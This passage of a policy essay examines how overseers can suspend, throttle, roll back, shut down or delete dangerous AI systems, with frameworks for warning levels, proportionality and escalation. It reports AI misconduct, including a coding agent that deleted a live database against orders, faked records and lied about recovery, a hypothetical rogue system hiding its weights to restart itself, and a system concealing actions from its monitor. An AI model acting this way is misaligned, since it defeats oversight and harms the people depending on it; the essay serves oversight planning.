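Suspension also gives the overseer time to collect evidence before it does anything permanent. Suppose it suspends all 2,088 flagged models and runs an independent second test. The 121 models that fail again stay suspended. The other 1,967 can return to service. Nine of them are dangerous, so the chance that any given one is dangerous has fallen to about 0.5%. Deleting every flagged model immediately would have destroyed 1,998 harmless ones. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the prospect of better information is a reason to hesitate before an irreversible step, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

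*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out a formal rule for an AI agent deciding whether to act on stored information. The agent may act only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and no greater than the loss from not acting. The probability of a large loss must also be below a cap, because the expected loss can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. The agent gathers more information whenever the expected benefit justifies doing so. An overseer could use the same rule to decide whether to restart a suspended model.

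Waiting for more evidence can be the riskier choice, because an overseer who investigates while the model keeps running exposes other people to the danger. An overseer who suspends the model should start investigating at once, because a long suspension becomes harder to reverse as customers move to rivals and engineers find other jobs.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula gives absurd results when the possible loss is large enough. Suppose an official values human extinction at $1,000 trillion. The threshold for a $200 million suspension falls to 1 in 4 million, and no test can measure a probability that small. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal larger and larger rewards for his wallet, until the exchange looks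 worthwhile even though Pascal thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep his promise.

An official who wanted to stop a company for other reasons could do the same by describing a bigger catastrophe whenever someone questioned the evidence. The company could reply that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a plague that would kill everyone. The formula can't settle the dispute because each side's case rests on a number it made up.

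Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. But the paper does not show that the probability is 5%. Making a risk a priority is also far less drastic than shutting down a model, so the argument supports research and monitoring better than it supports an order against a particular company.

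One remedy is to require a minimum standard of evidence. An official would have to cite something the system had done, a test it had failed or specific intelligence about it. That rules out Bostrom's mugger, who offers no evidence. But there might be no such evidence before an unprecedented catastrophe. Removable Defects points out that well-run systems stop producing examples of disaster, so their detectors have to learn from history, simulations and the failures of others. A numerical minimum could also exclude small risks that add up to a large one. If officials ignored every risk below 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 laboratories each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the officials would be ignoring a combined risk of nearly 10%.

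Another remedy is to require that the danger be imminent, which rules out acting on speculation about distant dangers. But the last chance to act may pass before the danger counts as imminent.

Individual rights could also limit what officials may do, regardless of the calculation. Such rights could forbid officials to bomb an occupied data centre over a one-in-a-million danger, however large a loss they imagined. If the rights were absolute, though, officials could not violate one person's rights even to save a city. Many philosophers who defend rights allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and an official could claim such an exception by imagining a large enough disaster.

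Most interventions are best handled by requiring a minimum standard of evidence, because the main drawback is that officials will miss some dangers nobody had a specific reason to suspect. Developers don't need to meet this standard to pause their own models. For measures that could kill people, officials should also have to respect rights, and any exception should require strong evidence that the disaster they are trying to prevent is likely.

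### Warning levels and missing thresholds

No loss-of-control disaster has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead adapt a method that American intelligence analysts used during the Cold War to watch for signs of attack. In their method, an indicator is a type of behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence of that behaviour. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift.

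Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Drift means that a system's safe behaviour gradually weakens after release.

The framework turns indications into five levels of severity above a baseline.

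| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or more frequent and sophisticated behaviour |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
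| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether overseers can still reverse the situation. As the level rises, the evidence gets stronger but the available measures get weaker, so *e* in the formula falls. This is a good reason to suspend a system at Level 3 or earlier, when suspension is still likely to work.

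The levels are difficult to apply to a single case. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this kind of behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The combination of these three indicators, the concealment and the measurable harm all fit Level 4, but the researchers also describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2.

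An agency that used the scale to trigger orders would have to decide whether meeting one criterion is enough. It would also need separate evidence about the particular model, because the levels mostly describe AI systems in general and have no probabilities attached. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They acknowledge that dangers may develop in unforeseen ways, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond.

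Seven months earlier, Somani and colleagues found in a study for the research organisation RAND that governments had no common framework for analysing these risks. Experts had not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Companies' safety policies had inconsistent procedures for escalating risks, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The researchers recommended shared detection criteria, standard benchmarks, regular escalation exercises and protection for employees who report dangers.

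Better thresholds will not help officials who lack the facts to apply them. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report that governments in a simulated crisis depended on the information the developer chose to share. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes setting thresholds on tests of dangerous capabilities and planning safety measures for each threshold in advance. Planning ahead would save time in an emergency, but capability tests are a poor guide to *p*.

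Thresholds can also miss the incidents they are supposed to detect. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a procedure with eight criteria to ten cases to see which would prompt an international response. The procedure escalated five, produced a lesser alert for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but harm made up of many small incidents was harder to assess. At the peak of one case, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour, and no single image would have met the threshold for severity. The procedure escalated the case only because one criterion groups incidents with a common cause.

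Gomez and colleagues also criticise California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act for requiring most reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable unless someone acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization already requires governments to report a single case of smallpox. Requiring a high probability of harm makes sense before a disruptive intervention, but it is too strict for a report, which takes little effort and may give an overseer the evidence it needs to decide on a suspension.

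## The measures available and the order in which they escalate

An overseer needs options short of a full shutdown because weaker evidence can justify a milder measure. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list of such options for AI developers, based partly on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They call the list a toolbox because a developer can combine measures from its five groups. Four of the groups limit a model's users, how often they can use it, its capabilities and the purposes they use it for, and the fifth is shutdown.

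The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same term, "deployment corrections". Besides making companies able to cut off users and stop their systems, it would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the system, or reducing its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting a capability
- suspending the system
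- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) claims that companies with AI systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill does not guarantee that companies could throttle their systems, because it includes slowing a system only among the measures that the Secretary must consider. An official could order a company to slow its model and then learn that the company was unable to do so. The bill was still in a House committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so Congress could still require companies to be able to slow their systems.

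The graduated list is not strictly in order of severity. Moving operations to a backup is listed last, after shutdown, but it makes a shutdown less harmful, and the backup has to be ready beforehand.

The table below arranges ten measures roughly from mild to severe. An overseer need not try each one in turn.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to bystanders | Reversible? |
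|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Developer or operator | Nothing by itself | Everything | Some loss of privacy | Yes, except for the lost privacy |
| Blocking particular users | Developer or provider | Use through those accounts | Everyone else's use | Innocent users may lose access | Yes |
| Slowing the system | Developer, provider or cloud firm | Harm that depends on speed or volume | Every function, at a lower rate | Delays | Yes |
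| Disabling a capability | Developer, or the operator for an agent's tools | One kind of action | The rest of the system | Lawful users lose that function | Usually |
| Returning to an earlier version | Developer | Faults that the new version introduced | Older faults | Products built for the new version may fail | Yes |
| Suspension | Developer or provider | New output from the copies it runs | Other copies and earlier instructions | All users lose service for a time | Yes, except for users' losses |
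| Full shutdown | Developer or provider | The same, with no planned return | The same | Users must find a replacement | Yes, while the weights survive |
| Seizure of weights or operations | A court or state | The owner's control | The service, if the new manager keeps it going | Small if service continues | In law, but officials may keep copies |
| Cutting power to a data centre | The centre's operator, or a utility | Every machine on the site | Copies elsewhere | Other customers on the site lose service | Mostly, after a slow restart |
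| Deletion | Whoever holds the copies | Any future use of those copies | Copies in other hands | Users lose any chance of its return | No |

### Measures that keep the system in use

Closer monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on what it finds. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI overhauled its response system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because the activity is paused if staff can't decide. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but catching a known attack is easier than catching a new one. Anthropic tested its own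 monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

A developer can block suspicious accounts or allow only approved customers. Neither works well when people reach the model through another company's app. The developer may be unable to tell the app's users apart, and would then have to block the whole app to stop one of them.

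When a company restricts access to a model, it can keep essential services running by exempting approved customers, but the exemption is only safe if their accounts are secure. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, agents built on a company's model help to destabilise a small country's government. The company caps the number of requests per hour but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy firms. In another of their cases, attackers get past a model's filters and obtain instructions for making airborne rabies. That company considers exempting its approved customers but cuts off everyone, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

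Slowing a system works best against harm that grows with the volume of its output, such as mass disinformation or password guessing, and it gives people more time to respond. It does little to prevent harm from a single answer, such as one that explains how to make a pathogen.

Disabling a capability can mean filtering the model's output, taking away an agent's web browser or limiting how many steps it can take without approval. Developers can also retrain a model to refuse certain requests, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers the model away from dangerous output without removing the ability to produce it. Limits enforced by separate software are more dependable. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends placing the switch outside the agent so that the agent cannot override it. From there, the switch can revoke passwords and isolate the agent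 from other systems. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a tool that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account.

Returning to an earlier version is attractive because customers keep a working product. In April 2025, within days of releasing an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. Going back works only if the older version lacks the fault. If the developer is unsure, it may have to withdraw several earlier versions as well.

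### Suspension and full shutdown

Suspension and full shutdown stop the same running copies, but customers may wait out a suspension if they expect the model back within days, whereas after a full shutdown they will start rebuilding their products around another model. An overseer that suspends a model without giving a return date may therefore unintentionally cause the same losses as a full shutdown.

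Early shutdowns were easy because few people depended on the systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues use these examples to warn that companies may become less willing to withdraw models once many products depend on them. A shutdown could then break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They recommend that developers agree on fallback systems with customers in advance and write contracts that let the developer restrict service.

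They also list a moratorium, under which nobody may redeploy the model until an independent reviewer approves. A moratorium doesn't stop anything more than a suspension does, but it is more severe for the developer because the developer can no longer decide when to restart.

### Seizing weights or operations

Seizure can be a severe loss to the owner but barely affect users, because a court-appointed manager can keep the service running. Seizure is most useful when the danger comes from the people in charge and the service is too important to interrupt. But the manager would probably depend on the company's own engineers, who might quit or refuse to cooperate.

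A model's weights are harder to seize than a car because the owner can keep a copy. Unless officials find every copy, the owner still has the model. The officials also gain the model's capabilities, including any hacking ability that prompted the seizure. A court could later order them to return the weights, but it would struggle to confirm that they had kept no copy.

Taking the servers as well can hurt outsiders. When American authorities closed the file-hosting company Megaupload in 2012, people who had stored lawful files there lost access to them. The House bill avoids these problems because it grants no power to seize property. But if a company defied an order, officials could only fine it up to $20 million a day or ask the Attorney General to sue.

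### Cutting power and deleting weights

Cutting the power to a data centre stops every machine in it, including those of customers unconnected to the AI system. A utility may be unable to do this alone, because large data centres have batteries and generators. Officials would usually need the operator's help or physical access to the site.

Cutting power to a data centre can disrupt services for much longer than the power is off. In October 2022 a battery fire broke out at a data centre south of Seoul, and the operator cut power to the site. Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app, needed more than five days to restore all its services. A power cut stops an AI system quickly, but it does not prevent anyone from starting the system again, because the weights remain in storage.

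Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from running it again, but only if the overseer finds every backup. The developer may also have used the model's output to train smaller models, which would still exist. If the weights are already in secure storage, deleting them removes only the risk that someone will steal or restart them, and the overseer loses evidence about what went wrong.

### Narrow and broad switches at every layer

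Overseers can often stop the same activity at several points. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe possible kill switches at each layer of the "AI stack", which runs from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each layer offers narrow and broad options. An overseer can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block a single internet address or cut the connections between many.

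A measure that acts on software can be harsher than one that acts on hardware. Turning off a popular feature may affect millions of customers, while disconnecting one chip may affect a single customer.

The right layer depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider can restrict the criminal's account or block their internet address. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to take broader measures together. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official must find out before giving an order: where the incident originates, which measure or combination would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Finding the right company can be the hardest part, as it would have been for Hugging Face in July.

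Some researchers want an off switch built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that an overseer could stop a system by withholding the licence. Castro (2024) objected in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that such mechanisms would raise costs and make users fear that the US government could shut down their computers unilaterally. If that fear led foreign customers to buy other chips, the switch would reach fewer systems. Existing versions would also need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, according to Axios.

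### Gruetzemacher's severity classes

Most of these measures assume that someone can still control the system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for cases where nobody can and where regaining control would be extremely costly. He offers no response plan for cases where regaining control would be impossible, and instead recommends precautions, such as physical shutdown switches at power plants that no software can bypass.

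He distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, events move beyond human control even though nothing is working against the overseers. For example, many AI agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a financial market before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever the overseers do.

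Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically at a preset limit and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. In adversarial cases, officials choose each step deliberately, and harsher steps need approval from higher authorities. Every step stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Responses fall into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

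| Class | What the response disrupts | Circuit-breakers for accidental cases | Escalating steps for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI deployed against it |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks or robots | National emergency shutdowns, division of networks into separate parts, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
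| 2 | Power, production and other critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production to prevent an existential catastrophe |

Most of the ten measures in the earlier table belong to Class 0. A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent danger that humanity will lose control of its future. He generally advises against automatic triggers at this level because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but he allows them if an incident might leave people unable to respond.

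He would set the threshold for each class at roughly the damage the response would cause. This is a useful check on overreaction, but officials must apply it to the damage they can still prevent. If they waited until a system had done as much harm as a national power cut, they would probably be too late.

The framework's biggest practical difficulty is that overseers may not know at first which kind of case they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. A mistake would matter most when officials reset a circuit-breaker, because a hostile system might have hidden its weights across people's home devices, along with a program that restarts it when the news reports that restrictions are easing. He suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" to check them. Overseers should therefore trip a circuit-breaker without waiting for a diagnosis, but reset it only after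 ruling out an adversary.

### Three last resorts against a system that has spread worldwide

Even Gruetzemacher's harsher classes depend on officials being able to reach the infrastructure a system runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considered a system that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He assessed three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

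The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics. The strongest fields from each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many of the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.

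The pulse could also cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks cutting power to particular data centres would be better whenever officials can identify them.

A global internet shutdown would try to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examined three ways to do it:

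- **Routing.** The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, so Washington could not simply order them to act.
- **Domain names.** Officials could disable the root servers of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
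- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private lines would still carry some of it.

All three would harm finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and the second might hinder people more than the AI system. A shutdown would also only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

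The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and erase the rogue system's copies. He considers these tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to compete with it, and its makers could then lose control of it too. A hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

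Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, would use such tools mainly after containment, to remove what is left. The most important step in an emergency is to cut off a system's power or network connections immediately, and these tools cannot do that.

### What remains after a developer releases the weights

Developers can lose control of a system even if it never escapes, because some publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable".

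Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot monitor, block or slow their use of it on their own machines. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and users can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. Shutting down the developer's servers stops only the copies running there, and seizing or deleting its weights leaves downloaded copies intact. The House bill would have the Secretary consider how companies make weights available when revising which systems the bill covers, but an order to a company still could not remove copies from other people's computers.

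After a model's weights are published, the websites that host them can still remove them, which slows new downloads, and cloud firms can refuse to run the model. Refusal matters most for the largest models, since few people own enough hardware to run them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest requiring cloud firms to verify their customers' identities. They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

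Barnett and colleagues also discuss models that run only on particular hardware or that resist dangerous retraining, but neither technology is ready. Until one is, an overseer can use every measure only before the weights are released. Stolen weights create much the same problem, although fewer people can misuse them if the thief keeps them secret.

Open release makes a dangerous model hard to stop, but it also protects some bystanders. A hospital that runs its own copy of a harmless model does not lose service when the developer goes bankrupt or an official orders a shutdown.

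### Why the measures have no single order

Deletion is at the top of the ladder because it is permanent. Measures also differ in scope, duration and the harm they do to other people, and ranking them by any of these can give a different order. For example, suspending a model that hospitals use to check prescriptions is reversible, but patients could die while it is unavailable, whereas deleting an experimental model that nobody outside the laboratory uses harms no customers.

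A measure's scope and duration don't always increase together. A lifetime ban affects one user for decades, while an hour's power cut affects thousands of people. Duration can also make a lower step worse than a higher one. A company that would survive a two-day suspension might go bankrupt if an official capped its customers' requests for a year.

These differences complicate any law that requires the least restrictive measure, as California's plan would. Suppose criminals in one country are using a model to write malware. Blocking every customer in that country would cut off many innocent people. Disabling the model's ability to write code would leave most of those people unaffected but take the function away from programmers everywhere. Neither measure is milder in every respect, so the law would need to specify whose losses officials should try hardest to avoid.

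## Choosing a proportionate measure, and when to skip steps

When no available measure is milder than the others in every respect, an overseer has to weigh the protection each would provide against the losses it would cause. Constitutional courts do something similar when a government restricts a right to protect people, and many use a four-stage test.

| Stage | What the government must show | An AI measure that would fail |
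|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The restriction serves a purpose the law allows | Suspending a model to help a rival company |
| Suitability | The measure can advance that purpose | Closing a developer's servers when the danger comes from copies elsewhere |
| Necessity | No milder measure would serve the purpose equally well | Cutting off every user when blocking three accounts would end the danger |
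| Balancing | The harm is not excessive beside the benefit | Stopping an ambulance service's software to prevent small billing errors |

A measure must pass every stage. The government's measure fails the necessity stage only if a milder one would work equally well. A harsh measure that protects slightly more people than a mild one therefore passes that stage, and only the balancing stage can exclude it.

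In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Alexy (2003) treats the last three stages as parts of one principle of proportionality. He says courts apply it, openly or not, nearly everywhere they review laws against a constitution. American courts rarely use the test by name, so an American judge deciding whether an order under the House bill was "proportionate" would have less precedent to go on than a German judge.

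### The weight formula

Balancing is the vaguest of the four stages, and Alexy tries to give it some structure. His basic rule is that the more a measure damages one right, the more important the competing purpose must be. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious. For example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court regarded compulsory health warnings on tobacco products as a light restriction on the manufacturers. It considered the health risks of smoking a strong reason for the warnings, so they were plainly lawful. A ban on all tobacco products would have been a serious restriction.

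The same method can produce different answers within one case. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression. It judged the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine had given many public figures similar joke descriptions, and so held that damages for it were disproportionate. The court upheld the damages for the second insult because it found that insult a serious attack on the officer's dignity.

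Alexy turns the grades into numbers: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He also scores how reliable the factual claims on each side are, with 1 for a reliable claim, 1/2 for a plausible one and 1/4 for one that is merely not evidently false. A further number can reflect that some rights, such as the right to life, matter more than others in general, but it cancels out when the rights are equally important. In his weight formula the restriction is on top of the fraction, so a result above 1 means that the measure is disproportionate. For comparing measures it is easier to turn the fraction over, so that a higher number means a stronger case for acting. If the rights are equally important and the intrusion is certain, this gives

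*ratio* = (prevented harm × reliability) / intrusion.

A ratio above 1 supports the measure, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1, the formula does not settle the choice.

Critics object that the numbers give false precision to things nobody can measure on one scale. Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for such weighing, and Bernhard Schlink held that it comes down to subjective evaluation. Alexy replies that courts compare how much a magazine's money and an officer's dignity each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly, and that they give reasons others can criticise. He concedes that the scale must stay crude, because people can understand nine grades, such as "moderately serious", but not finer ones, such as "seriously slightly moderate".

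The reply answers the charge that balancing is arbitrary, but it does not justify the numbers in the formula. The Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis although it considered the evidence for the ban only plausible. With a serious harm to prevent and a moderate restriction of liberty, the ratio is 4 × 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1, which is just enough for the ban to stand. If the three grades counted as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the ratio would be 0.75 and the ban would be unconstitutional on the same facts. Alexy doubles the value at each step because he thinks rights should give stronger protection as an intrusion becomes more extreme. That justifies widening the gaps between grades, but not by any particular amount. He also infers that the restriction was moderate from the court's decision to uphold it, so the formula did not help the court decide.

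An overseer can still use the formula as a checklist, because applying it requires the overseer to state the harm, the intrusion and the quality of the evidence separately. The overseer should trust the result only if other reasonable scales give the same answer.

### A bed-allocation system in forty hospitals

Suppose an AI system allocates beds for forty hospitals. An audit finds that it has moved some patients up and down the waiting lists without recording this in the log its monitor checks. Nobody knows yet why, or whether anyone was harmed. The overseer is considering a full shutdown, after which staff would allocate beds by telephone. The overseer could instead return to last year's version and require staff to approve each allocation.

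Both measures have the legitimate aim of protecting patients. A shutdown is clearly suitable. The older version is suitable only if it does not also hide actions and the hospitals' software blocks any allocation that nobody has approved. If it meets both conditions and protects patients as well as a shutdown would, the shutdown is unnecessary.

If the overseer is unsure whether the two measures protect equally well, it must weigh the possible harm to patients against the intrusion each measure causes. The possible harm is serious, which scores 4, and the evidence is plausible, which scores 1/2. A sudden shutdown across forty hospitals is also a serious intrusion, so its ratio is 4 × 1/2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Returning to the older version causes some extra work and delay, an intrusion of 1, so its ratio is 4 × 1/2 ÷ 1 = 2. The overseer should choose the older version. Unlike the cannabis result, this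 one does not depend on the scale, because the older version also has the higher ratio with grades of 1, 2 and 3 (1.5 against 0.5) and with grades of 1, 3 and 9 (4.5 against 0.5).

The answer changes if the milder measure is less effective. If busy staff approve whatever the system recommends, the measure might prevent only a moderate harm, and its ratio would fall to 1. If it prevented only a light harm, its ratio would be 0.5, the same as for the shutdown. Even then, the overseer would have other options. It could give the hospitals twelve hours to bring in more staff and then shut the system down, which might reduce the intrusion to moderate and raise the ratio for a shutdown to 1. The ratio for an immediate shutdown would also rise to 1 if investigators confirmed that the system was endangering patients, because the reliability would then be 1.

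In this example the harm on both sides is to patients, so the overseer could estimate deaths on each side without having to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Expected weekly deaths from the fault | Expected weekly deaths from delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Older version, careful approval | 2 | 1 | 3 |
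| Older version, careless approval | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Shutdown, staff have practised | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shutdown, staff have not practised | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Careful approval is the best option whether or not staff have practised working without the system. If approval is careless, a shutdown is much better than the older version in hospitals where staff have practised, but worse where they have not. The overseer's ranking of these two measures therefore depends on how well the hospitals can cope without the AI system, as well as on the system itself.

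### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

In the example, eight of the twelve deaths from an unpractised shutdown result from the hospitals' dependence on the system. Such dependence builds up slowly. A hospital may keep its experienced bed managers for a year after adopting the system, then not replace them when they leave. Stopping the system is then more dangerous, even though the system is no safer, so the overseer needs a stronger case for a shutdown than it would have needed at the start.

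Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to survive without it or can no longer agree to turn it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more narrowly that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, provided they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, forty hospitals that can still allocate beds by telephone have kept an alternative.

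Proportionality therefore lets a provider protect its product from regulators by making it indispensable. During an emergency, an overseer must still count the harm a shutdown would do, because the patients who would die did nothing to create the dependence. The overseer can give less weight to the provider's lost revenue if the provider neglected to prepare a fallback. The better remedy is for a regulator to act before an emergency, by making a working fallback a condition of using the system and having hospitals run without the system for one day every few months. Gruetzemacher expects such preparation to make officials more likely to order a shutdown when they should, because they would know that the harm was manageable.

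### When gradual escalation is the wrong approach

Starting with a mild measure and waiting to see whether it works is usually sensible because it avoids needless harm. It is a mistake when waiting would cause more harm than the milder measure could avoid, which can happen in at least three situations.

One reason to skip steps is that serious harm may arrive before the overseer can work through them. Suppose an overseer has four measures and needs six hours to find out whether each has worked. If it expects serious harm in ten hours, it has time to test only one before it must use the measure it can rely on. If that measure itself takes five hours, because hospitals need a handover, there is no time to test any. The same reasoning applies to human emergencies such as the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, far less time than diplomacy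 and sanctions usually need. Lango, who favours force only as a last resort, believes armed intervention there would have been just.

Another reason to skip a step is that a mild measure may warn a system that could resist a stronger one. Police face a similar problem when they search a house. American officers must normally knock and announce themselves before they force their way in, which protects residents from violence and needless damage. In *Richards v. Wisconsin* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court let officers skip the knock if they reasonably suspect that it would be dangerous or futile, or would lead to the destruction of evidence. An overseer with similar grounds could suspend an AI system without restricting it first, but it would need evidence that this system could act on the warning. A chatbot that answers questions about cooking could not, and most systems that run entirely on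 their developer's servers probably could not either. Some mild measures, such as closer monitoring from outside the system, give no warning.

The last reason to skip steps is that the overseer may soon lose the chance to act. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights at noon, an overseer who sends a warning letter in the morning may have no useful measures left by the afternoon. This is a reason to act early, but not always to act harshly. An order to postpone publication for a week would leave every later measure available and do the developer little harm.

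An overseer that skips steps should choose the mildest measure that would work in the time available, which may still be much milder than the most severe one. If it starts with a quick suspension, it can then relax the restrictions one at a time, following the same steps in reverse.

### Measures that are bound to fail

An overseer can skip steps and still use force only as a last resort. *The Responsibility to Protect* does not require states to try every peaceful option before using force, but it does require reasonable grounds to believe that the untried ones would not have succeeded. A rule that required trying every option could never be satisfied, because a government can always send one more diplomatic note. By the same standard, an overseer need not send a warning to a company whose staff have already said they will ignore it.

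This exception could make the rule meaningless, since anyone who wants to use force can claim that nothing milder would work. In March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that his team needed months to complete its main tasks in Iraq. American leaders had already dismissed inspections as futile, and the United States invaded later that month to remove weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

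AI would make this abuse easier. An official could argue that a deceptive system will only pretend to comply with a mild restriction, and so skip every mild restriction for any system that has ever concealed anything. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the Richards case. Wisconsin's highest court had held that police never need to knock when they investigate serious drug crimes, because drug dealers are often armed and can destroy evidence quickly. The Supreme Court replied that the same could be said of many other crimes, and required police to have reasons for not knocking that are specific to each search. It still upheld the search of Richards's hotel room, because he had seen a uniformed officer at the door and slammed it shut.

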